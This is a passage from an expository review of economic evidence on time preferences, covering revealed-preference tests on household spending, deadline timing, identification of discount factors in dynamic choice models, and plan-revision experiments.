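People who live alone provide a more direct check, because they should look like exponential discounters if disagreement between partners is the only reason households fail the test. Cosaert and Potoms tested 172 year-long records from singles and 1,880 from couples, and 26% of the singles and 11% of the couples were consistent with exponential discounting. Selten's index was 0.13 for singles and −0.03 for couples, so couples did slightly worse than random spending. The difference supports the collective explanation, though singles and couples may differ in other ways. Disagreement between partners can't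 be the only reason households fail, because 74% of the singles failed too.

### Savouring and habits

Cosaert and Potoms have a different explanation, in which people enjoy looking forward to things. A restaurant meal in December gives some pleasure in October and November, so delaying the meal can make sense. In their model, the weight on this anticipated pleasure can grow by up to 20% with each quarter the meal is delayed.

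Such a person might keep postponing the meal, because less time is left to look forward to it as the date approaches. Cosaert and Potoms assume that anticipation matters more towards the end of the planning period, by just enough to cancel this effect. The person then keeps to the original plan, so the model is time-consistent.

The model Cosaert and Potoms tested fits 49% of the singles and 46% of the couples, while only 23% of random paths pass. The article's introduction and conclusion give the share of real records that fit as about two thirds, but its results don't support that. Selten's index is 0.27 for singles and 0.23 for couples, about three times the quasi-hyperbolic model's 0.074. The comparison isn't exact, because Cosaert and Potoms used four quarters and eight groups of goods, while the quasi-hyperbolic test used up to eight quarters and 14 groups.

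Among the consumers who passed, spending on restaurants, cinema and long-distance travel rose over the year, most clearly for restaurants. Spending on tobacco and milk showed no clear trend. This pattern fits the savouring explanation better than a general rise in spending would, but the model's test is easier to pass for consumers whose spending rises, so some increase was likely in this group.

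Models of present bias and savouring depart from exponential discounting in opposite directions, with present bias putting extra weight on consumption now and savouring on consumption later. Both were tested on records from the same survey, and each fits a little under half of the records it was tested on. A good fit to realised spending is therefore weak evidence even about the direction in which people depart from exponential discounting.

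Habits are another possible time-consistent explanation. Cosaert and Potoms report that a model of habits, which Demuynck and Verriest tested on the Spanish survey in 2013, scored about 0.15 on Selten's index, also higher than the quasi-hyperbolic model.

### News, borrowing limits and wrong prices

All of these tests become weaker if households can receive unexpected news. Cosaert and Potoms measured how much weaker by letting the marginal utility of money drift from its predicted value by a set percentage each quarter. With a tolerance of 1%, the savouring model scored about 0.26. With 2.5% it scored about 0.2, and with 5% it scored only 0.02 for singles and 0.03 for couples.

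Five per cent is not much. If relative risk aversion is 3, a household that cuts its consumption by 2% after bad news raises its marginal utility by about 6%. Choosing couples with steady jobs makes large shocks less likely but doesn't rule out revisions of this size.

A household that would like to borrow but can't is short of money now compared with later, so its multiplier tends to fall over time, whereas present bias makes the multiplier rise. Blow and colleagues remark that a sophisticated present-biased household resembles an exponential one that would like to save more but can't. Borrowing limits therefore can't produce the same pattern as present bias in a perfectly patient household (δ = 1). Cosaert and Potoms found that a model of patient consumers with borrowing limits and no taste for savouring could explain less than 20% of the records they studied.

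If δ can take any value, however, an exponential model with borrowing limits fits any spending record that satisfies GARP, as the records of nearly 94% of households in the Spanish data do. A very impatient exponential household would borrow as much as it could and then spend whatever came in each quarter. A researcher who sees neither its income nor its credit limit can therefore attribute every change in its spending to a change in one of them.

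Errors in the price data matter too, because discounted prices changed by only about 0.5% to 1% a quarter. When Cosaert and Potoms allowed for price errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the savouring model's score fell to 0.16 for singles and 0.11 for couples. Errors of 10% in the quantities made little difference. Cosaert and Potoms also report that price errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make all of Adams-Prassl and colleagues' data consistent with exponential discounting. Errors that large are around ten times the usual quarterly price change, so this result doesn't show that ordinary measurement error explains the failures.

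### Measuring the size of a failure

The tests so far treat a household that narrowly misses the optimum the same as one that behaves erratically. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2024) instead measures how far each household is from exponential discounting, using an efficiency level e between 0 and 1. A household passes at level e if its choices would be optimal if the cost of every alternative were divided by e. At e = 1 this is the usual exact test, and as e approaches 0, any behaviour passes.

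For example, the household that consumed 1 unit at a discounted price of 1, then 2 units at a price of 2, spent 1 + 4 = 5. If δ = 1, it could have had the same total utility by consuming 2 units first and 1 later, at a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. It wasted a fifth of its money, so its efficiency is 0.8. A lower δ would make its choice look worse, because it would have paid more for later consumption that it valued less.

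Gauthier applied the measure to checkout-scanner records of 494 American households from June 1991 to June 1993. The data cover 375 products, including coffee, cereal and ice cream, in four-week periods. Gauthier splits the efficiency index into two factors, one for stable tastes over goods and one for consistency over time, which multiply to give the total:

| Efficiency index | Lowest | Average | Highest |
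|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes (GARP) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Consistency over time | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Exponential discounting overall | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

No household was exactly consistent with exponential discounting, and the average one did about as badly as the household that bought twice as much at double the price. Most of the shortfall came from the timing of purchases. But anything that disrupts the timing affects the time factor, even if preferences are consistent. Coffee and sugar keep for months, for example, so a household may stock up during a sale and buy none for several weeks. Its purchases would look erratic even if its consumption were steady.

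The discount factors that Gauthier recovers also seem to reflect something besides impatience. They average 0.877 per four-week period, so a year's delay would reduce a payoff's value by about 82%, compared with about 16% for Blow and colleagues' average δ. Gauthier's range of δ for each household is only 0.005 wide on average, partly because the method uses the highest efficiency level at which the household passes, and few values of δ remain at that level. A narrow range therefore doesn't mean that the estimate of the household's patience is precise.

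An earlier paper, *Robust Inference on Discount Factors* (Gauthier, 2021), uses the same scanner data but allows for errors in the recorded prices. Gauthier looks for the smallest price corrections that would make a household consistent with exponential discounting, then tests whether errors of that size are plausible. Because this test alone would reject very few households, Gauthier also limits how much income a household may waste. With this limit, many households are consistent with exponential discounting. Their discount factors differ, and income, education and age do not account for the differences.

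## Evidence from the timing of actions and from repeated discrete choices

Spending records include prices, which limit how a researcher can explain a household's choices. Many other records have no prices and show only when someone did something, such as pay a fine, or which of a few options they picked in each situation. A software agent's log is usually closer to this kind of record, since it lists the situations the agent met and the action it took in each. Economists make up for the missing prices by assuming that people face similar choices many times, which lets a researcher estimate how often they choose each option.

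### Why people rush before a deadline

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a person who must do a task once before a deadline or face a penalty. Each day the person learns how burdensome the task would be that day, then either does it or waits. Each day's burden is an independent draw from a single distribution, which the person knows but the researcher doesn't. The researcher does know each day's exact completion rate, the share of people who do the task that day among those who haven't done it yet.

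The person does the task today if today's cost is lower than the cost of waiting, which takes into account that the task may cost less on a later day. Early on, many chances of a low cost remain, so the person accepts only a low cost. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances remain and the person accepts higher costs. Heidhues and Strack prove that the completion rate never falls as the deadline gets closer, whatever the person's β and δ and however naive they are.

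A last-minute rush is therefore no evidence of present bias, because exponential discounters rush too. Some researchers had assumed otherwise, and Heidhues and Strack mention a study in which Brown and Previtero classified people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is an exponential discounter whose median daily cost of paying is about 2.7. The other is a sophisticated present-biased discounter with β = 0.8, whose median cost is lower, at about 1.6, but varies more from day to day. Their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are about 73% on the last day.

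### Two people with the same completion rates

A task with only two days shows how present bias can be impossible to detect. A penalty of 10 is due after the second day, and δ is 1. The daily cost takes one of three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| | Exponential, β = 1 | Present-biased, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | 0, 8 or 12 | 0, 4 or 12 |
| Cost of waiting on day 2 | 10 | 5 |
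| Does the task on day 2 if the cost is | 0 or 8 | 0 or 4 |
| Cost of waiting on day 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Does the task on day 1 if the cost is | 0 | 0 |
| Completion rates | 1/4, then 1/2 | 1/4, then 1/2 |

On day 2, waiting means paying the penalty, which the present-biased person counts at half its value. On day 1, the exponential person expects waiting to cost 0/4 + 8/4 + 10/2 = 7. The present-biased person expects it to cost 0/4 + 4/4 + 10/2 = 6, and halves that to 3. This person could be naive or sophisticated, because either type would correctly predict what they will do on day 2.

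If the middle cost is 8β, the completion rates are 1/4 and 1/2 for every β between 0 and 1, not just for β = 1/2. A more present-biased person puts off tasks with lower costs, so a researcher who doesn't know the costs can always attribute the same delay to stronger present bias by assuming lower costs.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this works in general. For any completion rates between 0 and 1 that never fall, any penalty, and any β and δ, some distribution of costs produces exactly those rates for a sophisticated person, and a possibly different one does so for a fully naive person. For the sophisticated case, they build the distribution by placing possible costs at the points where the person would switch between acting and waiting, much as in the two-day example.

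A falling completion rate would refute the model under both exponential discounting and present bias, so it could not distinguish between them. The test also needs data from one person or from people who are alike. If 30% of a group always acts on the first of three days and everyone else on the last, the group's completion rates are 30%, 0% and 100%, although each member's own rate never falls. And if the distribution of costs can change from day to day, no pattern can refute the model, because the researcher can suppose that the task was free exactly as often as people did it.

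### Estimates that depend on an assumed distribution

Researchers can estimate β by assuming that the costs follow a particular type of distribution. Heidhues and Strack show how much the estimate depends on which type they assume. They simulate an exponential discounter who has five days to do a task with uniformly distributed daily payoffs (all values within a range are equally likely). The researcher knows that δ is 1 and knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, but not the shape of their distribution.

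If the researcher correctly assumes a uniform distribution, the estimate of β is 1. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives 0.82, a logistic 0.76, a Laplace about 0.63 and an extreme value distribution about 0.57. The normal distribution fits the completion rates so closely that the researcher would have little reason to suspect a mistake. More data doesn't necessarily help. In a variant where the person is naive and the true β is 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the researcher observes longer deadlines.

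Knowing the mean and variance of the cost isn't enough to rule out time-consistent preferences either, if the penalty is unknown. Adding 5 to every cost and to the penalty leaves the exponential discounter's decisions unchanged, and so does doubling them all. A researcher can therefore adjust an exponential explanation to match any mean and variance of the cost.

### Asking what people would pay to be rid of the task

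Researchers would learn more if they also knew what the person would pay, at the end of each day, for someone else to do the task immediately. In the two-day example, the exponential person would pay up to 7 after the first day and 10 after the second, and the present-biased person would pay up to 3 and 5. If the researcher knows that the penalty is worth 10 and that δ is 1, they can calculate β from the second amount.

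The answers are less useful if the penalty is unknown. Suppose the person is sophisticated, δ is 1 and the task never brings an immediate benefit. The exponential person's answers and completion rates are consistent with any β from about 0.47 to 1, and the present-biased person's with any β from about 0.25 to 0.67. The second range excludes exponential discounting because it doesn't include β = 1. But the exponential person's answers could also have come from someone with β = 1/2 and a penalty of 20.

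Longer tasks narrow the range because the option to wait for a better day loses value at a rate that depends on how much payoffs vary. In the simulation with uniform payoffs, Heidhues and Strack find that five days of such answers are consistent with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even when the researcher knows δ. Twenty days of answers determine β closely if the researcher knows δ, but a researcher who doesn't know δ still can't reject a β of 0.84.

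In this model, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer days on which the task might be easy. Offering people one would therefore not help here, since a person who turns it down may still have a self-control problem. The result doesn't cover tasks that start to bring benefits as soon as they are done, such as joining a pension scheme, where a present-biased person may want an earlier deadline.

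### Why repeated choices don't reveal the discount factor

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly chooses from a few options, and each choice affects the situation, or state, they face next. In a 1987 study, the economist John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet, decided when to replace the engines. The state was a bus's mileage since its last engine replacement, so each replacement reset it to zero.

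The utility of each option is a fixed number for each state plus a random shock that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. Researchers usually assume they know the distribution of the shocks. With the standard distribution, the log-odds of choosing one option over another (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference between the options' values. An option's value is its utility now plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow.

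Consider a driver who collects reward points by buying petrol. The driver is close to a reward and buys petrol half the time, so the log-odds of buying are 0. Suppose that next period is the last, and that the driver's choices in it show that buying now would add 2 units to its expected value. If u is the utility of buying now and not buying is worth 0, then

0 = u + 2δ.

The equation has a solution u for every δ. The driver may care nothing about the future and be indifferent to buying petrol (δ = 0, u = 0), or may dislike stopping for petrol but want the points (δ = 0.9, u = −1.8).

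Rust proved in 1994 that the discount factor is not identified without further restrictions, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) sets out the argument for an exponential discounter who faces the same problem every period. The researcher picks any discount factor δ below 1, sets the utility of one option to zero in every state, and converts the choice probabilities into differences in value. From these the researcher calculates how much of each difference comes from the future, and attributes the rest to current utility. The resulting utilities reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, so no record of states and choices, however long, can refute the model.

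Researchers have usually just assumed a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning. In discrete choice models, setting one option's utility to zero also has no effect on the fit, but it can change predictions about how people would respond to a new policy.

### Variables that change only the future

An exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects future payoffs but not current utility, can supply the missing information. In a 2018 study of petrol rewards, for example, Rossi assumed that drivers get the same immediate utility from a purchase however many points they have.

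Suppose the driver buys petrol 29% of the time when further from the reward, where buying adds only 1 unit to next period's expected value. The log-odds of buying are then about −0.9, so −0.9 = u + δ. Since u is the same as before, subtracting this equation from the first gives δ = 0.9, and so u = −1.8.

The answer is reliable only if the restriction holds. The driver may have collected more points by the summer and also need more petrol then. In that case, a driver with δ = 0 could make the same choices if their utility were 0 when close to the reward and −0.9 when far from it. We can't tell from the choices which explanation is right.

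With an exclusion restriction, however, the data can refute the model. If the driver bought petrol only 18% of the time when far from the reward, δ would have to be about 1.5. If the driver bought more often when far from the reward than when near it, δ would be negative. A researcher who requires δ to be between 0 and 1 would reject the model in both cases, but wouldn't know whether the exclusion restriction or another assumption was false.

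In longer problems, one restriction may not be enough to determine the discount factor δ, because the value of future options also depends on δ and the equation is no longer linear in it. Abbring and Daljord give a three-state example in which 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices exactly, since the person may care little about a large difference in future payoffs or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord also prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only a finite number of discount factors can fit, provided that the variable changes future payoffs or choices.

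Some simpler problems, such as those where one option ends or resets the process, have only one solution. Zurcher's problem is of this type, because the future looks the same after every engine replacement. In his case, the exclusion restriction would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves consider questionable.

A second restriction can rule out false solutions. In another example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But in a simulated sample from this population, the solutions were 0.25 and 0.68 for one restriction and 0.16 and 0.91 for the other. The closest match was between the two low values, 0.25 and 0.16, which are far from the true value of 0.90.

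All of this relies on knowing how the shocks are distributed. Abbring and Daljord report a result by Norets and Tang that if the distribution can take almost any form, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is again consistent with the data. Heidhues and Strack found the same difficulty with deadlines, where the unknown distribution of costs could account for any degree of present bias.

### The dispute over the mammography study

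In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang applied a model of this kind to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. They wanted to know whether present bias and naivety help explain why many women don't, and reported evidence of both. Their model allows for partial naivety, where people expect some present bias in future but misjudge how much. It therefore has three unknown discounting parameters: δ, the actual β and the β that people expect their later selves to have.

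Fang and Wang claimed that enough exclusion restrictions would determine all the parameters for almost every data set the model could generate. Their proof relied on having more equations than unknowns. Under certain conditions, such a system has no solution for almost every conceivable data set. They reasoned that since the model had generated the data, the true parameters must be a solution, and therefore the only one.

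Abbring and Daljord (2019) pointed out in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* that the second step doesn't follow. A result for "almost every" data set allows exceptions, as long as they are a negligible share of all conceivable data sets. But when there are more equations than unknowns, every data set that the model can generate is one of those exceptions, so the theorem doesn't determine how many solutions these data sets have.

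A similar problem arises if three receipts for the same meal and drink show only the total. They give three equations in two unknown prices. The model requires the three totals to match, so almost any three numbers would contradict it. Even when the totals match, they don't determine the two prices. Abbring and Daljord use an example with this structure to show that a model can meet Fang and Wang's definition of identification even though no data set determines its parameters.

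They call the claim void and the proof incorrect. They also call the proof incomplete, because Fang and Wang didn't check a condition that their theorem requires. The comment doesn't show that the mammography estimates are wrong or that the parameters can't be identified. It leaves the partially naive case open.

### Two restrictions for a sophisticated agent

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) give a sounder result for sophisticated agents in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They first prove that without restrictions, any β and δ can fit any choice probabilities, just as any δ can in the exponential model. They then show that two exclusion restrictions, the minimum for two unknowns, usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ. Abbring and Iskhakov released the paper in 2025.

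Two periods of data aren't enough to separate present bias (β) from ordinary discounting (δ), however many restrictions the researcher has. The driver's choices in the two-period example determined only the weight on the next period, which is βδ for a present-biased person. A weight of 0.9 could mean β = 1 and δ = 0.9, or β = 0.9 and δ = 1.

With a third period, the driver's first self wants the second to weight the last period by δ, but the second will weight it by βδ. This conflict affects how much the first self gains from passing points on to the second. If a restriction that applies to second-period choices reveals βδ, another that applies to first-period choices can separate β from δ.

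More generally, each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ whose coefficients come from the data. If the problem ends at date T and the restrictions apply at dates a and b, at most (T − a)(T − b) pairs of β and δ can satisfy both equations. In a problem with no end date and J states, the limit is J², so six states could leave up to 36 pairs. These limits don't hold if the two equations share a factor, as they do when both come from the second-to-last period and so contain only the product βδ. Each remaining pair fits the choices perfectly with its own set of utilities.

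If no pair of β and δ fits, the researcher can reject the model together with its restrictions. For example, if one equation requires βδ to be 0.4 and the other requires δ to be 0.3, β would have to be 1.33, but present bias requires β to be below 1. The choices would then contradict both exponential discounting and sophisticated present bias, unless one of the exclusion restrictions was false.

Abbring and colleagues believe their results support identification of a related model that Chan used to study welfare benefits, and possibly of Fang and Wang's model. But their method doesn't readily extend to naive people, because it infers what people expected to do from what they later did.

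Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, avoid this problem when one option permanently ends the process, such as dropping out of school. They assume that the utility of each option in a given state is constant over time and that the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices reveal differences in current utility. Choices in the two periods before it then determine β and δ, for both naive and sophisticated people. For sophisticated people, any four consecutive periods can be enough, even if the researcher never sees the last one. Wang and colleagues see their result as complementing Heidhues and Strack's, which applies when the distribution of the shocks is unknown.

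### Why β and δ are hard to separate in practice

Even when choices determine β and δ in principle, the separate estimates may be imprecise. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of βδ were fairly close to the true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4. An exponential model fitted to data from the same present-biased people gave a δ of 0.40.

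β and δ enter the equations mostly as a product. In the three-period problem, only one term distinguishes them, and it is proportional to βδ × (δ − βδ). This factor is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the simulated people and zero for an exponential discounter with δ = 0.4. If the factor multiplies a one-unit difference in expected future value, it changes the log-odds of a choice by 0.04, which shifts a 50% probability of choosing an option by about one percentage point.

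Many restrictions don't necessarily solve this. Abbring and colleagues also studied purchases of four brands of margarine. A rival brand's price affects what a shopper expects to buy later but not how much they enjoy the brand they buy today, which gave the researchers 3,400 pairs of states to compare. They say β and δ were hard to separate there too, although the released text omits the estimates because the data are proprietary.

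They conclude that exclusion restrictions only indirectly capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. They suggest basing future tests on the reversals themselves or on demand for commitment devices.

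## Evidence from experiments that record plans as well as actions

Suppose someone asks the naive agent, before it joins the gym, what it wants to do once it has a membership. It says it wants to exercise, but then it buys the membership and goes home. Liking the membership card could explain those actions, but not why the agent preferred exercising to going home before it joined and reversed that preference afterwards. An observer who has a record of the plan can see the reversal without knowing any of the rewards.

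The sophisticated agent makes no plan that it later abandons, but it would reveal the same conflict by accepting an offer that commits it to exercising. Comparing choices from several menus is one way to infer such off-path behaviour, but an experimenter can ask about it directly.

In a revision experiment, people choose once in advance and again when the time comes, and the experimenter randomly picks which choice to carry out, which gives people a reason to answer honestly both times. In a commitment experiment, people can bind themselves to the earlier choice, sometimes at a price. Such an experiment detects only people who foresee their change of mind, while a revision experiment also detects naive people, who don't. A cheaper design has people make a series of binding choices between payments on different dates in a single session. It records their plans but no later choice to compare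 them with.

### Putting off dull work

In *Working Over Time* (2013), published as a journal article in 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger studied both plan revision and commitment. They recruited 102 people through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of dull computer work. The tasks were copying blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took just under a minute.

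In week 1, people divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, and in week 2 they divided them again. Each time, they chose at five exchange rates, with each task moved out of week 2 adding between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks to week 3. The experimenters picked one of the 20 allocations at random and required people to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7 however they had divided the work, so people were choosing only when to work. Every week they had to do ten tasks of each kind before making any decision, so they knew how tedious the work was even when choosing in advance.

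The main analysis covers 80 people. They assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in week 1, but only 24.1 when choosing in week 2, a drop of 9%. The estimated β was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03, and δ was about 1. Among individuals, 56% showed present bias and 29% showed the opposite.

The same people showed little or no present bias when they divided money between dates, with β estimated at 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices were included. A person's β for money was also almost uncorrelated with their β for work. Augenblick and colleagues had expected money to be a poor guide, because people can borrow and save money outside the laboratory but can't do the same with Greek transcription.

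In week 4, people could choose whether their advance decisions would count with probability 0.1, as in the first round, or 0.9. When both options were free, 59% chose 0.9, which committed them more firmly to their advance decisions. In the first round, these people had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, while the others had cut theirs by 0.9 tasks. This link between cutting immediate work and choosing commitment is evidence for present bias, since a time-consistent person who expected new information would prefer to stay flexible.

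However, 91% turned commitment down when it cost 25 cents, and 90% accepted it when flexibility cost 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this, partly because it isn't clear how much people should value the chance to reallocate such work.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offered 100 participants various wages and asked how many transcription tasks they would do. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

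Participants also predicted their own later choices, and a fully naive person's predictions would match their plans. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, participants understood 9–18% of their present bias, so someone with a β of 0.83 would expect it to be about 0.97 or 0.98. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for commitment in the earlier study, although slight awareness may be enough to make people choose commitment when it is free.

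Drawing lots to decide which choice takes effect may make present bias look smaller than it is. In the first round of the Berkeley study, each decision that people made in week 2 had only a 9% chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once just before starting. The workers showed far more present bias when the consequence of their choice was certain.

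### Committed choices made on one date

Echenique and colleagues applied their axiom for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which requires committed choices, separately to each person in two existing data sets from experiments of this kind. In the first, from Andreoni and Sprenger, 97 people each made 45 decisions about dividing tokens between an earlier and a later payment. In the second, from Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 1,060 members of an American internet panel each made 12 decisions about dividing $500.

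| Model | Pass rate, 97 people | Pass rate, 1,060 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β at most 1 | 29.9% | 21.6% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any positive β | 29.9% | 22.2% |
| Any weights that fall with delay | 39.2% | 27.8% |
| Any weights at all | 42.3% | 29.9% |
| A separate utility function for each date | 51.6% | 43.3% |

Allowing for present bias explained no one else's choices in the first data set and only six more people's in the second. The tests had very high power on both data sets, unlike the test of stable tastes on the Spanish survey, so the low pass rates are informative.

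In the first experiment, more than 80% of the people who passed the exponential test never took any money on the day itself. Because β affects only trade-offs between the present and later dates, their choices could not reveal it. This can't fully explain why present bias added almost nothing, because it also added almost nothing in the second experiment, where more than half of the people split the money in all 12 decisions.

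About 95% of the people who failed even the most permissive test had a more basic inconsistency. Some of their choices implied that they didn't mind waiting at all, so δ had to be 1. But someone with δ = 1 should take more money on the dates when it is cheaper, and some of their other choices broke this rule.

Even if people were clearly more impatient about today than about later dates, choices from a single session would not show that their preferences change. They may care more about that particular date, as Strotz's champagne drinker does about 26 September, and still do so when it has passed. An experimenter has to ask them again later to find out.

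Asking again can also reveal reversals that have little to do with temptation. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, recorded people's plans and followed what they did over several dates. They found widespread reversals but also a demand for flexibility, and concluded that impatience and present bias were not the only influences on people's choices. People have good reason to want flexibility if they expect to learn something before they act.

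### How news can reverse a choice

In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week. About half chose a healthy one. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, about 20% did. Strack and Taubinsky show that time-consistent people could produce the same figures, although researchers often cite the experiment as a clear case of changing preferences.

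Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day, in which case the healthy snack is worth 5 units more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is worth 1 unit more. For someone who doesn't know in advance how they will feel, the healthy snack is better on average by

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2,

so they choose it. Now suppose that 38% of people don't know how they will feel and 62% already do. In advance, everyone in the first group chooses the healthy snack, as does a fifth of the second group, and 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 is about 0.50. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and only the 20% who are overfull choose it.

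The changes all go one way, as a theory of temptation would predict. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches to the healthy one. (Strack and Taubinsky's working paper gives 38%, but a fifth of the uninformed people turn out to be overfull and don't switch.)

The explanation works because an observer can tell from a choice which snack a person prefers, but not how strongly. Even if a person would prefer the healthy snack on only one day in a hundred, choosing it in advance makes sense if it is better by more than 99 units on that day and worse by 1 unit on each of the others. The observer can rule out time consistency only if people choose the healthy snack in advance and then always prefer the unhealthy one on the day.

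Strack and Taubinsky prove that much the same is true when there are many options along a scale, such as how much work to do now, and preferences are single-peaked. A person with single-peaked preferences has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. If the observer knows the person's full ranking in advance, the only pattern that contradicts time consistency is a pair of options whose ranking is certain to reverse later. For example, someone who plans to do half the work now would always have to end up doing less than half, or always more. The result holds even if the observer also knows exactly how often each later preference occurs. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study that has found such a pattern.

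When options have no natural order, as with six different snacks, choices may contradict time consistency even if there is no pair whose ranking always reverses. For example, the advance ranking may make an equal chance of getting any of three snacks clearly better than an equal chance of the other three, while every possible ranking on the day makes the first gamble clearly worse.

### How news distorts estimates of present bias

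News can also bias the estimate of β upward or downward. Suppose a time-consistent worker has to divide 50 tasks between this week and next, and the effort a week's work takes is proportional to the square of the number of tasks. The worker expects the two weeks to be equally hard and plans to do 25 tasks in each.

Just before starting, the worker learns that next week's work will be either half as hard as expected or one and a half times as hard, with equal probability. The worker's best choice is to do 16.7 tasks now in the first case and 30 in the second. The average is 23.3, below the planned 25, so the usual estimating equation would give a β of 0.87 although the true value is 1. If the news were about this week instead, the worker would do 33.3 or 20 tasks now, an average of 26.7, and the estimate would be 1.15.

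Strack and Taubinsky do similar calculations for people who plan an equal split but then do 45% of the work in the first period on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures roughly match the Berkeley study. The estimate of β also depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises, so they use two cost functions:

| What people learn between the two choices | β if cost is squared | β if cost is cubed |
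|---|---|---|
| How hard both periods will be, with equal and independent uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the later period will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard the first period will be | 0.72 | 0.41 |

The usual method amounts to assuming that people learn equally about both periods. In their supplement, Strack and Taubinsky derive the correction for log-normally distributed news. Log β rises by half the variance of log news if the news is about the later period, and falls by the same amount if it is about the first. If hardship in one period predicts hardship in the next, the estimates can range from 0.15 to 8.17.

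Strack and Taubinsky find that the data of Augenblick and colleagues are consistent with any β from 0.66 to 1.12 if the shocks can affect both periods, even after they discard the most extreme 20% of individual estimates. An economist could avoid this problem by assuming that people learned nothing between the two choices. The same people should then revise their choices in much the same way each time, but stable differences between people account for at most 2% of the variation in these revisions.

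Researchers can't put a person back in exactly the same situation to see whether they would choose differently without the news, as they might by restarting a software agent from a saved state. Adding the commitment choices doesn't narrow the range of β much, because people who expect news may turn down commitment despite having a self-control problem, and others may accept it by mistake.

In most revision experiments, people switch towards the more immediately gratifying option. Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and they don't dismiss the experiments as worthless.

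### Measuring the change in money

Observers can learn more if they know how strongly people prefer one option to another. Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up at a later date to get the snack they prefer.

Suppose each unit in the snack example is worth a dollar. On the day, there is a 0.2 probability that a person would pay $5 for the healthy snack and a 0.8 probability that they would pay $1 for the unhealthy one. The average is 20 cents in favour of the healthy snack, so a time-consistent person with no advance information about which snack they would prefer would have offered 20 cents for it. Someone who offered $1 is not time-consistent. An occasional strong preference for the healthy snack can no longer explain the reversal, because the experimenter has measured how strong that preference is.

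Augenblick and Rabin's experiment works similarly, because participants were paid after the day they did the work. When they decide in advance, the work and the pay are both in the future, so β reduces the weight of both equally, and they ask for just enough pay to make up for how unpleasant they expect the work to be. On the day, β reduces only the weight of the pay, so they ask for the amount that would make up for the unpleasantness, divided by β. With a β of 0.83, they ask for about 20% more on average, whatever they have since learned about how unpleasant the work is.

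This reasoning requires that the value of money be separate from the value of the snack or the disutility of the work, and that it not change with the news. The experimenter must also know how utility depends on money, which is easier for small sums because utility is then roughly proportional to the amount. Strack and Taubinsky consider these conditions plausible for Augenblick and Rabin's experiment.

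They are much less plausible for people with little money and limited credit. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) studied 1,013 poor households in Mali over three consecutive weeks. Participants chose between various sums today and 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) in a week, and between the same sums in one week and 300 francs in two weeks. People who demand a larger reward for waiting in the first case than in the second look present-biased.

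A household with time-consistent preferences can give answers that look present-biased when its income is temporarily low. For example, a household might discount exponentially with δ = 1, have logarithmic utility and be unable to borrow or save. It normally earns 3 units a week but has earned only 2 this week. Money is therefore worth 1.5 times as much to it today as it will be next week, so it would accept anything over 200 francs today instead of 300 in a week. But it would accept no less than 300 francs in one week instead of 300 in two.

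A week of high earnings can hide present bias in the same way. If β is 0.75 and the household has earned 4 units this week, extra money is worth less to the household today, which exactly cancels its present bias. It asks for 300 francs in both cases and appears time-consistent.

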